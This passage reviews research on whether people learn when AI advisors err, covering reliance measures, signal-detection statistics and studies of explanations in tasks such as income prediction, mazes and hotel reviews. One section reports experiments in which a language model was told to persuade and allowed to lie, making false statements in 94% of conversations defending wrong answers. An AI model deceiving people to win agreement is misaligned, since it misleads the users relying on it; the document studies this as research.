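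A curve can also be flat because reliance starts high. In experiment 4, the language model persuaded 83% of the people it contradicted on the first question. Among people who had seen it get four questions right, it persuaded 90% of those it contradicted on the fifth. That increase could be due to chance. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the 83% comes mostly from true claims. A fairer comparison gives a rise from 74% to 90%, but even this was hard to distinguish from chance in one of the researchers' analyses. When most people follow a model from the start, researchers can detect a loss of trust much more easily than a gain.

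These experiments test whether people learn *how often* an advisor is wrong. None of the advisors had a weak area, such as probability questions, for people to discover. With only two possible answers, an advisor that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, since people can choose the opposite. The results for bare hints suggest that people were learning something of this kind, because the advisor's record affected how often they followed a hint even though it gave them no argument to assess.

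### When knowledge and reliance come apart

After the fifth question in experiment 1, participants rated how often the advisor had said incorrect things, from 1 (rarely) to 7 (very often). They gave the always-wrong advisor an average of 5.6 and the always-right one 3.0. They also said they would be unlikely to follow the always-wrong advisor in real life (2.5 out of 7), yet it had just persuaded 61% of them. A researcher who saw only their choices might have concluded that most of them hadn't noticed its errors.

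The timing of the ratings weakens this evidence. People rated the advisor after seeing the correct answer to the fifth question, so someone who had trusted it until then, and was wrong as a result, could have given it a lower rating because of that mistake. Asking before the fifth question would have been better, although giving a rating might then have made people more careful.

People were also so unsure of their answers to the fifth question that Jones and colleagues estimate about 40% would have switched by chance. In experiment 3, where people were confident and right, the always-wrong advisor persuaded only 21% of those who had seen the correct answers. So people may have known in both experiments that the advisor was unreliable, but acted on that knowledge much more when they believed their own answers.

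When the advisor contradicted people on the first four questions of the experiment 3 conversations without correct answers, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its claim was true and 48% if it was false. These averages correspond to a *d*′ of about 0.93, more than twice the 0.43 that *Beyond AI advice* found across ten datasets. By the usual standards, these people were fairly good at telling right advice from wrong.

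But they didn't rely on the always-wrong advisor any less afterwards. They had resisted about half of its false claims, yet they responded to its false claim on the fifth question much as they would have if it had been right every time before.

The contrast between 81% and 48% needs some care because the figures come from different people. The always-right advisor made all the true claims and the always-wrong advisor all the false ones. Each question had only two answers, so people contradicted by a false claim had started out right, which should make them harder to persuade than people contradicted by a true claim, who had started out wrong. With bare hints, however, people adopted 25% of the true answers and 32% of the false ones, so knowing the answer at the start doesn't seem to have been enough, and something in the conversations helped people resist the false claims.

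Part of the explanation is that the language model sometimes conceded. Across the four experiments, it did so in 8% of the conversations where it had to defend a false answer, and in only one of the 1,467 where it defended a true one. Some of these participants may have raised good objections, but the model may simply have told others that they were right. Concessions were too rare to account for the full 33-point gap, but a study of conversations should still count them separately from errors that people caught themselves.

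In the terms used earlier, these people showed local understanding without global understanding. They often recognised that a particular claim was wrong but didn't conclude that the advisor was unreliable. Jones and colleagues suggest they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to blame the advisor.

The design may also have given participants little evidence of how accurate the advisors were. Every advisor agreed with two of a person's confident answers and contradicted two others. Anyone who judged the advisors by agreement, as Lu and Yin's participants did, would have found the always-right and always-wrong advisors equally good. Confidence was also a poor guide to whether an answer was right, since 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People might learn more about an advisor without being told the correct answers in a task where their confident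 answers are usually right.

Experiment 2 shows the first separation more weakly. Without seeing any correct answers, people rated the always-right advisor as incorrect less often than the other two (3.0 against 4.0 for each), but each advisor persuaded about 90% of them on the fifth question. People may have sensed a difference that didn't affect their choices, or they may have based the rating on how often they had rejected the advisor's earlier answers. In the second case, the rating isn't separate evidence of what they knew.

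Four conversations also give people very little to learn from, especially when the advisor contradicted them in only two. Each point on a learning curve therefore uses data from about half the people in a group, and one point in experiment 3 comes from only 18 conversations. The curve containing that point rose from 65% to 100% over the first four questions, then dropped to 38% on the fifth, which was much harder for the advisor to win.

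The advisors' errors were unusual, too. The researchers told the language model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, and it made false statements in 94% of the conversations where it argued for a wrong answer. A model that makes an honest mistake may defend it less skilfully or admit it when someone objects. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, whereas Marvin's errors cost workers 16 cents each. The experiments are good evidence that people can fail to learn from a model's errors, but they don't show how often this happens with ordinary models over months of use.

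### Stronger signs of learning

A control group can help show whether someone like Eva has learned about the model or about incomes. One group judges 100 cases with the model's predictions and sees the correct answers. A second group does the same without the predictions. Both groups then judge new cases with the model's predictions. The second group has had the same chance to learn what young graduates earn, but knows nothing about the model's record. If the first group rejects more of the predictions about young graduates than the second group does, and follows the model at least as often on everyone else, the most likely reason is the first group's experience with the model.

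Researchers can also look for behaviour that makes sense only if people know how the model fails. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers planted faults in an AI that controlled the player's units. When an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines, one fault made the units stop attacking and simply move towards the enemy.

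Players who understood their AI's fault were better at choosing when to use it. They could also position their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter of the map, so that the fault never appeared. A skilled player who didn't understand the fault might still switch the AI off at the right moment, but would have no reason to lure enemies away from that particular area. People can't show this kind of knowledge in a task where they can only accept or reject a prediction.

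Changing the model is another possible test. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes how people learn over many interactions what a model is good at, and how an update can make that knowledge out of date. Suppose that, once Eva has learned to reject predictions about young graduates, researchers replace the model with one that is right about graduates and wrong about the self-employed. She will keep rejecting the now-correct predictions about graduates for a while if she was relying on what she knew about the old model, but will start accepting them at once if she was relying on what she knew about incomes.

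Bansal and colleagues report that in their earlier work, replacing a model with a more accurate one could make people's decisions worse if the new model introduced errors where people had learned to trust the old one. People misjudged the new model, but their mistakes are good evidence that they had learned something about the old one.

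## Checking reliance against direct tests of what people know

If Eva has learned that the model does badly on young graduates, she may be able to say so. A researcher could ask her which people the model tends to get wrong, then compare her answer with her choices. Such comparisons test *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure.

Reliance has to pass two checks to serve as a measure of understanding. First, it should agree with other measures of understanding. People who rely on the model less where it makes errors should also do well when asked about those errors. Second, it should change when understanding changes. If researchers teach people where a model fails, they should then rely on it less there.

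The first check is easy to misread because both measures contain chance variation. A standard formula gives the correlation to expect:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If a reliance score has a reliability of 0.5 and a short quiz has 0.4, they will correlate at only about 0.45 even if they measure the same knowledge, so a low correlation may mean only that the quiz was too short. Knowledge of the task, rather than of the model's errors, may also produce a high correlation, so researchers should check whether it holds among people who are similarly accurate without the AI.

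### Ways of asking

The direct tests differ in what they ask about, and each has a weakness of its own.

| Test | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Says what the model will answer, without seeing its answer | She may know what it will answer but not whether that is right |
| Naming weak spots | Says which kinds of case the model gets wrong | She may be unable to put her knowledge into words, and a list of options gives hints |
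| Estimating accuracy by group | Says how often the model is right about, say, young graduates | She may report how hard the cases seem to her |
| Betting | Stakes money on the model being right | Her stake also depends on how she feels about risk |
| Judging a prediction | Says whether a prediction on the screen is right | With two possible answers, this is the same as doing the task |

Researchers can partly correct for some of these weaknesses. They can ask people to estimate the model's accuracy on young graduates and on everyone else, then score the difference between the estimates, which cancels out general optimism about the model. They can also ask about several groups where the model has no weakness, because asking only about young graduates suggests that the model does worse on them.

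Unlike ordinary reliance, a bet on whether a model will succeed doesn't depend on how well people could do the task themselves. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants first watched an AI tool succeed or fail at drawing diagrams from written prompts. They could then pay to have the tool attempt new tasks, and they earned a reward whenever it succeeded. People who had seen more errors were willing to pay less. Ana follows the model's predictions about young graduates because her own would be even worse, but a bet like this could show that she knows about the model's weakness.

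### Predicting a model and working with it

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a direct test with real decisions. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The AI explained half of its judgments by showing four other meals it had identified as similar, and the other half by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. It misjudged a quarter of the meals.

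In the first study, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They saw the explanation and the true fat content, but not the AI's decision. In the second, 102 people answered the question about fat themselves. Eighteen of them had no AI, 19 saw its answers without explanations, and 65 saw its answers with both kinds of explanation in turn.

| | Study | Example meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|---|
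| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | Predicting | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share preferring this AI | Predicting | 62% | 38% |
| AI's decision predicted correctly | Predicting | 64% | 64% |
| The same, when the explanation was wrong | Predicting | 40% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | Deciding | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share preferring this AI | Deciding | 37% | 63% |
| Right answer when the AI was right | Deciding | 78% | 81% |
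| Right answer when the AI was wrong | Deciding | 63% | 48% |

The people making decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, and 68% found them more helpful, but they caught more errors with the example meals (63%). People without the AI answered 46% of all questions correctly, about as well as by guessing, so those who saw the example meals were probably catching errors by using what the examples showed about the AI. For example, when the AI compared churros and chocolate sauce with sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce, its mistake was easy to see.

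People with the examples also rejected slightly more correct answers (22% versus 19%), so they may have been more suspicious in general. But the averages suggest that they were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a *d*′ of about 1.10, compared with 0.83 for people with the lists.

The direct test did not show this difference, because people predicted the AI's decisions equally well with either explanation. Since they could see the true fat content, predicting a yes-or-no decision meant predicting whether the AI would be wrong. They predicted correctly 64% of the time, well below the 75% they would have scored by always expecting the AI to be right. If every wrong explanation accompanied a wrong decision, people foresaw about 40% of the AI's errors but also expected an error in about 28% of the cases it got right.

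Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the two studies disagree because of mental effort. People can't predict the AI's decision without studying its explanation, but they can accept its answer without reading the explanation. In the first study, 61% said that the ingredient lists took more thought. When people had to make decisions, they may have skipped the lists and trusted the AI. They may even have thought the AI was more competent because its explanations were harder to follow.

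The first study also showed people the correct answer and hid the AI's, while the second did the reverse, so effort may not be the whole explanation. The studies used different people, so we can't check whether those who predicted the AI best would have caught the most errors. The basic contrast still seems solid, because the researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and found the same significant differences.

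They then watched 11 people, mostly graduate students, make the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the example meals, nine said they trusted them more and ten found them easier to understand. These preferences resemble those of people predicting the AI, although these participants did the task from the second study. The researchers suggest that talking through a decision makes people examine the explanations, as the later forcing designs were meant to do. Graduate students may have different tastes from online workers, but researchers who ask people to explain their reliance should still expect the request to change it.

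Some of the 11 also said that the example meals made errors easier to spot, but they accepted the AI's errors more often when the examples were shown. They either didn't notice that the main photograph showed a different food from the examples or thought it looked similar enough. So even people's own reports that an explanation helps them find errors are poor evidence that it does.

A direct test measures what people can work out when a question prompts them to look, whereas reliance reflects what they notice and use while busy with another task. The two can therefore disagree even if both are good measures. To validate a reliance score, the direct test should follow a session of ordinary decisions, so that it measures what people learned from those decisions without changing how they made them. Stated trust has a more serious problem, because in the second study it was higher for the explanation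 with which people caught fewer errors.

### Both measures in the same people

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested people's knowledge of a model and recorded their reliance in the same session. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people judged whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. For each of 32 cases, participants answered, saw the model's prediction and then answered again. The model's confidence was high in some cases and low in others. Afterwards, participants took a test of how well they understood the model and rated their own understanding.

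Some participants saw only the predictions, while the others also saw one of four kinds of explanation: how important each feature was to the model overall, how much each feature contributed to that prediction, similar cases, or a change to the case that would have altered the prediction. The researchers chose one task about crime and one about forests because people feel they know more about crime, as 83% of participants in a pilot study said.

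*Are Explanations Helpful?* tested whether each explanation helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain and calibrate their trust. The measures agreed most clearly on the forest task, where the paper reports that many of the explanations achieved none of these aims. This agreement is weak support for using reliance to measure understanding, because two insensitive measures would also both show no change. On the reoffending task, explanations that showed how much each feature contributed achieved more of the aims than the others did. The follow-up, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that this held even with a more complex model.

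The measures seem to have given different results for the fourth kind of explanation, which shows people what would have changed the prediction. It didn't appear to improve calibrated trust, even though people are thought to explain decisions to each other in this way. According to *Why not both?* (2025), Wang and Yin found that explanations of single predictions improved people's tested understanding, while explanations of the whole model improved the understanding they reported. If the finding about single predictions covers the fourth kind of explanation, people learned something about the model that didn't help them decide when to follow it.

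This could happen because most questions about a model aren't about its errors. *Why not both?* adapted Wang and Yin's test into nine questions. Three were about which features mattered most or least to the model, two were about what change would alter a prediction, two required people to predict the model's output, and only two were about whether a prediction was correct. Someone could answer seven of the nine correctly without knowing anything about when the model is wrong.

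In the experiment, 112 people took this test after judging 16 cases from an updated version of the income task, with a threshold of $100,000. They judged each case before seeing the model's prediction, and four groups then received increasing amounts of help. The first group saw only the prediction. The second also saw the model's confidence, the third also saw how often the model correctly identified high and low earners, and the fourth also saw how much each attribute mattered, overall and for that prediction.

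| What the questions tested | Group with explanations compared with the prediction-only group |
|---|---|
| Which features matter overall | Better |
| Which feature matters most in one case | 64% right, compared with nobody |
| What would alter a prediction | Better |
| What the model will predict | Better |
| Whether a prediction is correct | No detectable difference |

These results fit Chen and colleagues' theorems. Explanations taken from the model helped people understand its predictions but showed no sign of helping them understand its errors. Reliance showed the same pattern as the last row of the table. People with explanations switched to the model's answer in 34% of disagreements, compared with 50% for people who saw only predictions, and their final accuracy rose no more than that of people who saw the model's confidence without explanations. A researcher who compared reliance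 with the whole test would conclude that the two measured different things, but reliance would look like a much better measure if compared with only the two questions about errors.

That agreement is limited evidence, because judging whether a prediction is correct was almost the same as the main task, so the two results were likely to agree. The test also had only 28 people per group and two questions per person, so it could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. A better test would have asked for which kinds of people the model's predictions tend to be wrong, because knowing about salaries isn't enough to answer that.

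People's ratings of their own understanding did not predict their test scores well. None of the people who saw only the predictions could name the feature that mattered most in a particular case, yet they rated their understanding about as highly as those who saw the explanations.

### What Stall Catchers players could say about the errors

Stall Catchers is an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood is flowing or stalled. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, gave 58 players a simulated assistant that was right about 30 of every 40 videos. A third of the players, roughly, had each of three versions:

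- One made five errors on stalled vessels and five on flowing ones.
- One missed stalls. It called nine stalled vessels flowing and made only one error on a flowing vessel.
- One raised false alarms. It called nine flowing vessels stalled and made only one error on a stalled vessel.

Players first judged 60 videos alone. They then judged 40 with the assistant, seeing the correct answer after each, and another 40 with the assistant but without the answers. By the end, each player had seen 20 of the assistant's errors, ten of which the feedback had revealed. The researchers asked players which kind of vessel the assistant made more errors on.

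| Assistant | More on stalled | Equal | More on flowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Missed stalls | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| False alarms | 1 | 10 | 5 |

Most players with a lopsided assistant thought its errors were balanced. When asked whether they knew what types of errors their assistant was making, 72% of all players said no or weren't sure. Inkpen and colleagues concluded that players seemed unable to tell the types apart. Of the 12 players who thought a lopsided assistant was lopsided, nine chose the correct side. They may have known a little about its errors, but guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time.

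The question was also easy to misunderstand. An assistant that raises false alarms mistakenly calls flowing vessels "stalled". A player who noticed that its "stalled" answers were unreliable might reasonably have said that it made more errors on stalled vessels. Asking how often the assistant was right when it said "stalled", and how often when it said "flowing", would have avoided this confusion.

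The players' behaviour did differ between assistants. The next table shows how much of the assistant's advice they followed in the last 40 videos, and how often they would have given the same answers without it. The second figure is estimated from their accuracy on each kind of vessel when they worked alone, and it assumes that the assistant's errors fell on videos of average difficulty.

| Assistant | Wrong advice followed | Expected from players' skill | Right advice followed | Expected from players' skill |
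|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44% | 34% | 77% | 66% |
| Missed stalls | 52% | 42% | 80% | 68% |
| False alarms | 32% | 25% | 80% | 66% |

Players followed 32% of the wrong advice from the assistant that raised false alarms and 52% from the one that missed stalls. Players working alone recognised about three-quarters of flowing vessels and fewer than three-fifths of stalled ones, so their own skill predicts a gap of 17 points, close to the actual 20. Without this comparison, players would seem to have learned one assistant's weakness and not the other's. Each assistant's advice made players a little more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong.

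The nine most accurate players followed 91% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice, while the 16 least accurate followed 77% and 64%. The top nine could have achieved this seemingly excellent reliance by ignoring the assistant, because they were right 88% of the time both with it and without it.

In this study, the direct test helped correct a misleading reliance score. Jones and colleagues found a gap in the other direction: people rated an advisor as unreliable, but many still followed it. Neither measure consistently gives higher estimates of people's knowledge than the other.

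These assistants allowed a more specific behavioural test. The false-alarm version's "flowing" answers were right 11 times out of 12, but its "stalled" answers were right only 19 times out of 28. For the version that missed stalls, these figures were reversed. Players who had learned this would follow "flowing" more readily than "stalled" from the first assistant and do the opposite with the second. Skill can't easily explain this reversal, because a player is equally good at recognising flowing vessels with either assistant.

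### Giving people the knowledge

Researchers can also tell people where a model fails and see whether their reliance changes. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people. Each person worked on one of three tasks, either with no AI, with an AI, or with an AI and warnings about where it often fails. A typical warning read "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

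Every participant judged 30 cases. Twenty were ordinary, and the simulated AI got 19 of them right. The other ten came from two groups of five where it did badly, getting two right in one group and one in the other. The warnings appeared only on these ten cases.

| Task | The AI's weak groups | Detectable effect of warnings on those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | None |
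| Labelling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | None |
| Identifying birds | Two species of wren; two species of woodpecker | More accurate on woodpeckers, no change on wrens |

The woodpecker result is the best evidence that reliance can reflect knowledge of errors. People could tell the two species apart fairly well without the AI, did worse when they saw its answers, and recovered when they were warned that it confused the two. Random assignment makes it unlikely that those who saw the warnings just knew more about birds. But this was only one of six weak groups. With about 25 people per condition, the study could easily have missed moderate effects on the others.

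The hotel review results are more puzzling. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. But a review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversed it on the others could have got 26 of the 30 right, or 87%. The AI got 73%, and people who saw the warnings averaged less.

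Participants may not have worked out what the warnings implied. They may also have doubted them, because the researchers had told everyone that the AI was 90% accurate. Or they may have understood the warnings and still preferred their own reading of the review. Telling these explanations apart would require a direct test of what people took the warnings to mean. When reliance doesn't change in a study like this, the teaching may have failed, or reliance may be a poor measure of what people learned.

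Time may have been part of the problem, since people seem to have needed practice to use the warnings. The warnings were on the screen from the beginning, but on the reviews, people who had them started out about as accurate as people with the AI alone, then improved by about 0.6 percentage points per case, or 18 points over the session.

Cabrera and colleagues also concluded that warnings made people rely more on the AI in ordinary cases, where no warning appeared. A general rise in reliance is plausible, but their results don't establish it. For the reviews, having the AI raised accuracy on these cases by about 14 points and having the AI with warnings raised it by about 21, but both groups were compared with people who had no AI rather than with each other. On the satellite images, the two gains differed by only about one point, and on the birds the researchers found no significant difference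 between people with and without warnings.

If people really did trust the AI more when no warning appeared, that could itself be a sign that they understood the warnings. The AI was right on 95% of the cases without a warning, compared with 73% of all cases, so someone who understood the warnings would have good reason to trust it more on those cases.

The trust questionnaire didn't detect any of this. People who saw warnings and people who didn't gave similar answers on how helpful the AI was, how much they trusted it and whether they would use it again.

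### Reliance can move for the wrong reason

Two of the groups in *Why not both?* provide another version of this check. Both saw the model's confidence, but only one also saw its success rates for high and low earners. When participants were unsure and a confident model disagreed with them, those without the rates switched to "less than $100,000" 60% of the time and to "more than $100,000" 57% of the time. Those with the rates switched 89% and 41% of the time, respectively.

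People had apparently learned that the model was good at "less" and poor at "more", and acted on it. But the figures were *recall* rates, the share of people in each income group whom the model identifies correctly. To decide whether to believe a prediction, a person instead needs to know how often predictions of that kind are right. Suppose the model correctly identifies 91% of low earners, the rate in the study, and 59% of high earners. The table shows its predictions for 100 people from each group, 75% of which are right overall.

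| | Model predicts "less" | Model predicts "more" |
|---|---|---|
| Earns less than $100,000 | 91 | 9 |
| Earns more than $100,000 | 41 | 59 |
| Share of predictions that are right | 69% | 87% |

The model misses many high earners because it predicts "more" sparingly, so its "more" predictions are usually right. People who saw the rates should have become more willing to switch to "more", not less. The experiment also used equal numbers of high and low earners, so if rates like these held for its cases, participants adjusted their reliance in the wrong direction. Consistent with this, their answers were right 58% of the time after they switched, compared with 67% for people who saw only the model's confidence. The numbers are small, and *Why not both?* treats its analysis of switching as exploratory.

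People adjusted their reliance in response to information about errors, as the second check requires, but they based the adjustment on a misreading of that information. A direct question, such as how many of the model's "more" predictions are right, would have revealed the misreading.

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested sentences with spelling or grammar mistakes. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched one that also explained how it worked. The researchers expected the second group to let fewer mistakes through. That group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but its letters contained more grammatical errors, and it tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions.

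Rismani and colleagues suggest that people trusted the assistant too much because they felt they understood it. The result needs to be replicated, because a pilot study with eight people had the opposite result. In the pilot, mistakes appeared in 22% of the suggestions accepted by people who had learned only how to use the assistant, compared with 11% of those accepted by people who had also learned how it worked. The longer video taught people about the system but not about the planted mistakes, which anyone with good English could spot by reading carefully. Knowing more about the system therefore gave people little extra help in finding errors, and it may have given them a reason to read less carefully.

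A stronger experiment would teach a randomly chosen group which kinds of cases the model gets wrong, test them on new examples, and then record their reliance on the model in further cases without reminders. The payoffs would need to reward rejecting the model in its weak areas. If those who passed the test relied on the model differently, and those who failed did not, the researcher would have evidence from both checks.

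## Drawing conclusions about explanations

Most researchers show people an explanation with each prediction and hope they will work out where the model fails, instead of telling them directly. If people then make better decisions, the explanation may have helped them understand the model's errors. To judge whether it did, a reader needs to know how often people followed right predictions and how often they followed wrong ones, both with and without the explanation.

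Suppose that in a task with two possible answers, people without an explanation follow 70% of a model's correct predictions and 50% of its wrong ones. The table shows three ways an explanation could change these rates.

| | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | *d*′ | Accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if the model is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
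| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | 66% | 60% |
| Following rises on both | 85% | 70% | 0.51 | 74% | 58% |
| Following falls on both | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | 54% | 60% |
| Following moves in opposite directions | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | 76% | 70% |

If people follow both correct and wrong predictions more often when they see an explanation, it has probably just made them more willing to accept whatever the model predicts. If they follow both less often, they have become more suspicious, although this would count as a success in a study that reported only overreliance. The results show that people got better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones only if they follow the correct ones more and the wrong ones less. Even then, they may have learned about the task and not the model.

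With the good model, the second and last rows have almost the same accuracy. A persuasive explanation can therefore look nearly as useful as one that helps people find errors.

The overall rate of following doesn't distinguish these patterns either, because with the good model it rises in both cases, from 66% to 82% in the second row and to 72% in the last. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed predictions more often when a language model added a neutral explanation, which could fit either row. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports results for right and wrong advice separately. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, without measurably reducing how often people overrode wrong advice. The effect on following didn't differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so these results aren't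 evidence that people got better at telling the two apart.

### When the model is far better than people

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. Eighty workers saw each display, and each worker judged 20 reviews.

| What workers saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
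| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar reviews, one real and one fake | 69.7% |
| The prediction and a heatmap of the ten most influential words | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The model alone was right 87% of the time, so anything that made workers follow it more was bound to raise their accuracy. Workers who saw the heatmap were over ten points more accurate than workers who saw only the prediction. But they followed 78.7% of predictions, and if they had picked that 78.7% at random, they would still have been right 71.2% of the time, little more than one point below their actual accuracy. Their accuracy and rate of following imply that they followed about 79% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones.

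Lai and Tan also tested a placebo heatmap that shaded words at random. Workers who saw it followed 73.4% of predictions, significantly more than workers who saw the prediction alone. The real heatmap had a larger effect, so it did matter which words were shaded. But shading well-chosen words can persuade people to follow predictions without helping them spot mistakes.

Workers followed right predictions more often than wrong ones under all five displays that Lai and Tan compared, and the researchers concluded that people could identify the model's mistakes to some extent. The difference was statistically significant for only two displays, the stated accuracy and the random heatmap. Random shading can't have helped workers spot the model's errors. Each worker saw fewer than three errors on average, so chance may largely explain which displays reached significance.

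Workers followed the model more often when the researchers falsely told them it was about 50% accurate, no better than a coin flip, than when they heard nothing about its accuracy. Adding that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times" lowered the rate by about ten percentage points, roughly to the rate without any accuracy statement.

### When people and the model are equally accurate

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) listed eight earlier studies in which explanations seemed to help. In all eight, the model would have done better alone than people did with its help. For their own study, they therefore chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people.

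| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law-school admission questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Positive or negative? | Positive or negative? | Choose one of four answers |
| Cases per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| People's accuracy in pilot studies | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Model's accuracy | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Model errors per person | 8 | 8 | 7 |

About 100 people took part in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the model's prediction and confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words supporting the model's answer, words supporting each of the two answers, or the second kind only when the model was unsure. For the admission questions, the explanation was a short written argument. On the review tasks, people earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying a model that was right 84% of the time.

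On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the model's prediction and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting the model's answer. On all three tasks, people who saw the prediction and confidence were more accurate than either people or the model alone, but adding explanations brought no detectable further gain. Explanations that a researcher wrote or selected by hand did no better.

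On the beer reviews and admission questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they followed it more often in both cases. People and the model were about equally accurate on their own, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out and average accuracy barely changed.

The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong, people who saw highlights were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues note that the model made most of these errors on reviews that people found easy, and suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught people to rely on it less. That is possible, since everyone saw the correct answer after each case. But the result comes from only eight reviews, and another eight might have given a different one.

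Showing both sides when the model was unsure was more promising, because people then agreed with the model less in the cases where it was more likely to be wrong. Their accuracy still didn't improve. The model was right on 18 of the 25 reviews where it was least confident, so people who distrust it on all 25 will lose more correct answers than they gain unless they can tell which seven it got wrong.

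### Explanations that let people check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer quickly. If it labels a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review to find out that the reviewer was disappointed.

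Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In all five cases where it did, people with the AI outperformed both the AI and people alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, predictions and confidence scores had been enough without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. The tasks that allowed checking, such as trivia questions and mazes, also have definite answers, whereas many of the others involved predicting what people would do.

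*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers a better test because it varies, within a single task, how hard the AI's answers are to check. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, while people working alone in pilot studies found it 83.5% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

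The researchers expected people to weigh the effort of checking against the risk of accepting a wrong answer. In an easy maze, finding the exit takes about as little effort as following the line, so the line shouldn't change much. In a hard maze, it saves a lot of work. Across five experiments with 731 people, the results mostly fitted this account:

- The highlighted line reduced overreliance in the hard mazes (50 squares by 50). It made no detectable difference in the easy or medium ones.
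- Written directions ("left, up, right") for the same route didn't reduce overreliance compared with the suggestion alone.
- When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion.
- People overrelied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

The third result comes from 15 people who saw three errors each, or 45 chances to overrely. If the true rate of overreliance were 6%, a group of that size would still have about a one in 16 chance of never overrelying.

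In the hard mazes, people with the line were more accurate overall, so they were probably telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Overreliance could also fall if the line made people suspicious of every suggestion, but general suspicion of an AI that is right 80% of the time would be unlikely to make them more accurate.

### Whether checking counts as understanding the model

Someone who sees the line cross a wall knows that this suggestion is wrong, which is local understanding of a model error. This understanding depends on knowledge of the task, as we would expect from Chen and colleagues' theorem, because the person has to know that a route can't go through walls. It doesn't require knowing when the AI tends to fail, so someone who had never seen the AI before could spot the error on the first maze.

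Participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments could become excellent at catching errors without learning how any real model works, because the experiments gave them almost nothing else to learn. The researchers spread the errors evenly over mazes with short, medium and long routes so that participants wouldn't notice that the AI did worse on one kind. They also simulated the AI, so no model had followed the highlighted routes.

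The highlighted line and the written directions also described the same route, so they gave people the same information about the AI, but only one of them reduced overreliance. A difference in reliance between two explanations may therefore reflect only how easy they are to use. Fok and Weld accept a similar consequence of their argument, that an explanation can misdescribe how the model reached its answer and still help people make a decision if it lets them check the answer.

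In more ordinary tasks too, making claims easier to check can raise people's trust in correct claims and lower it in incorrect ones. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened the analysis behind a chatbot's claims about a dataset. In one experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In another, they tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with either no explanation or the underlying code. People can judge a claim by inspecting the analysis, regardless of what they know about the chatbot.

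To test whether people have learned anything about the model, researchers can give them a session with explanations and then show them new cases with predictions only. People who learned where the model fails should keep some of their advantage over a group that never saw explanations, while people who only used the explanations to check individual predictions should do no better than that group.

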